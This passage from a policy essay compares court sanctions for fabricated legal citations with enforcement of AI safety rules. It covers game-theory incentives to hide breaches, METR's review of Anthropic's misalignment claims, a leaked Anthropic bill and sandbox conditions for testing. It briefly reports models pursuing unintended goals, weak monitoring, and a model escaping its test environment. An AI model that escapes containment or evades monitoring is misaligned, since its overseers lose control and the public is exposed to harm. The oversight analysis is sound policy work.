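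| Reward for candour | Common, but up to each judge | Possible through binding promises, so far untested |
| A future and a record | Many judges, with no shared record | A few firms that meet the same regulators repeatedly |
| Consistency | Hundreds of judges | One AI Office in the EU, several authorities in the US |
| A way back | Public criticism can outlast the fine | Binding promises can close a case |
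| Reparable harm | Usually, if someone notices before the ruling | Sometimes not |

Developers will deal with their regulators for years, which should favour compliance, but a company that thinks it is in a decisive race may still evade. In Scholz's game, complying costs a firm less than evading if it gives next year's costs more than half the weight of this year's, and he put that weight at 0.8 for an average industrial company. If a company believes there is an even chance that the race will end within a year, after which nothing the regulator does will matter, the weight halves to 0.4. With Scholz's figures, evading then costs $3 million in total and complying $3.3 million, so the company evades.

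Competition on speed also makes compliance more expensive for a company acting alone. A developer that spends an extra month on tests may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that reliably binds every developer costs each one less than taking the same care alone, since none falls behind the others. Lawyers have less of this problem, because checking citations rarely takes long enough to lose them a client.

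Detection is the largest difference. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach from a company blog post. Regulators will need such disclosures for some time, so it matters how they treat companies that make them. If Alphabet thought outsiders had a one-in-ten chance of discovering an incident, hiding it would have an expected cost of at most $1.2 billion. Disclosing the incident would save the company money only if it cost less than that.

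The AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a breach, and any commitments under the code, when it sets a fine. It does not list self-reporting as a factor. The Commission could still consider it under the general requirement of proportionality, but announcing in advance that companies that report themselves will receive lower fines would encourage more disclosure. OpenAI disclosed its breach and then faced questions from Brussels and a lawsuit in California. Other companies may conclude that disclosure leads to regulatory questions and lawsuits, although Hugging Face might have exposed the breach even if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

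Some of the harm would also be permanent, because a regulator can't undo a cyberattack the way a judge can disregard a brief with fake cases. And if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and a recall will not get the copies back.

### How hard a breach may be to prove

Even a well-informed outsider can be uncertain about a developer's safety claims, as METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, showed in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.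 METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

It would be hard to build a case on this. In California, Anthropic could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and point out that a critical reviewer had reached the same conclusion. EU law may be more demanding, because a poor risk assessment could be a breach even if its conclusion is correct. But the Commission would have to say what an adequate assessment looks like, which is much harder than checking whether a cited case such as "Varghese" exists, because specialists don't yet agree on how to rule out misalignment.

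METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would probably have overrated the monitoring. The Commission can avoid this mistake because it can demand a model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company turn off logging so that the company can't track what the inspectors do.

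The Commission may not have enough people to use that power fully. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), campaign groups and researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to verify the computing power and test results that companies declare. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which also leaves inspectors less to examine.

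### A last resort that needs proof of imminent catastrophe

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

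Requiring a court's approval is not unusual. Ofcom needs it to block a website in Britain. The requirement protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. Wrongly blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars and deprive the public of something useful.

The word "imminent" is more of a problem because a government lawyer would have to prove both that a risk was high and that the catastrophe was about to happen. Even with unusual access, METR could only guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. A model might make cyberattacks on hospitals much more likely over the next two years without anyone being able to say when the first would come. Thousands of people might be using the model by the time someone could.

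Developers would know this as well as the government does. Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air applies here. Companies discount a threat they think the regulator can't carry out. The EU's emergency power also requires urgency, but the Commission needs only evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, and it can act before going to court. These looser conditions make the threat more believable, but they also make mistakes more likely.

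Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would not have required evaluators to be licensed, which could let developers choose a lenient evaluator. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. That change addresses the complaint about state laws but leaves the standard for blocking a model unchanged.

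If blocking a model is hard to do, that matters less when regulators have lesser measures that work. If officials could inspect models, order companies to fix particular faults and impose fines that grew with revenue, they might rarely need to block a model. Overriding state laws without replacing their penalties would remove some of those lesser measures just as blocking became impractical.

### Guidance first, or conditions before release?

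Supporters of starting with guidance can argue that little is known about which safety tests work. A binding rule written in 2026 could force companies to run tests that are useless by 2027. Regulators also need to learn from the companies, and people who expect punishment tend to show inspectors only what they must. The AI Office accepted some of this when the code came out, saying it would treat signatories that needed time to carry out their commitments as acting in good faith.

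Companies have the least reason to share information when it would hurt them, which is when a regulator needs it. OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated voluntarily after the summer's breaches, and the AI Office still had to demand more. This is a good reason to back requests for information with penalties early on, but it does not show that the AI Office should have set detailed safety standards years ago, before anyone knew what to put in them.

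The case for binding conditions before release rests on the risk of irreversible harm. Escalation responds to one breach in order to prevent the next, so it is of little use if the first breach could be a catastrophe. Airlines may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. On this view, a developer should likewise have to show that a model is safe enough before anyone outside the company can use it.

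An approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If METR is right that current methods can't confidently rule out misalignment, officials would either reject every advanced model or approve some on evidence they know is inadequate. Such an approval could reassure people who ought to be worried. A condition that applied only at release might not have prevented either of the summer's breaches, because both happened during testing.

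Binding conditions would make more sense if they covered things an inspector can confirm today and applied at the stage where the danger arises. For example, a company could have to show that its test computers have no route to the internet before it tests whether a model can hack. It could also have to keep records of what the model does and report any escape within a fixed time. None of this requires agreement on how to measure misalignment. The Commission already covered part of it in its first requests, when it asked whether models run in environments they can't break out of. Questions without settled answers, such as how much evidence of good behaviour is enough, could stay in the code until researchers know more.

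### What carries over from the courts

The Upper Tribunal's form, on which lawyers vouch for their citations, is probably the most useful thing AI regulators could borrow from the courts. An executive could sign a similar statement listing the tests the company ran, the model version it tested, the dates, and the outsiders who saw the results. The EU's code already requires a signature from someone who can bind the company, but that person only promises future conduct and doesn't confirm facts.

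Such a statement works best on questions with definite answers. An inspector with access to a company's records can find out whether it ran a test, just as a court can find out whether a case exists. Experts may disagree in good faith about whether the results show that the risk is low, as they may about whether a case supports an argument. A signed claim that a model is safe would therefore do little, but the Commission could check a signed list of tests and would have a clear reason to fine a company that had lied.

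Courts have also learned to treat people who admit their mistakes differently from those who hide or repeat them. Developers should respond to this difference at least as strongly as lawyers do, because they face the same regulator again. A shared record would be easy to keep for so few companies. The evidence from American industrial plants, which fits courts worst, fits these companies much better. The AI Office could treat companies that have had a serious breach the way inspectors treat plants with a bad record, asking for more access to their models until they have fixed the problem, whether or not they signed the code.

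Courts detect fabricated material mainly through opposing lawyers, who receive every brief and want to find mistakes in it. Rival AI developers can't play this role because they can't see each other's safety tests. Employees are the closest substitute, so protecting those who speak out matters more here than in court. The EU has opened a secure channel for them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

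Regulators also cannot copy the practice of letting someone correct a filing without penalty, at least for breaches that hurt outsiders. Replacing a false citation fixes the brief, but repairing a test environment after a model has escaped only makes another escape less likely. A lighter penalty for prompt repair still makes sense, but the victims also need compensation.

The AI Office will also have far fewer cases to learn from than courts, which have more than 2,000 decisions about fabricated material, enough in principle to compare penalties. It may see a handful of serious breaches a year, from companies that differ in size, products and openness. If it fines one company and sees no further breaches, that could easily be luck. It would get better evidence of whether a penalty had any effect by inspecting the same few companies repeatedly and recording how often they follow their own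 safety procedures.
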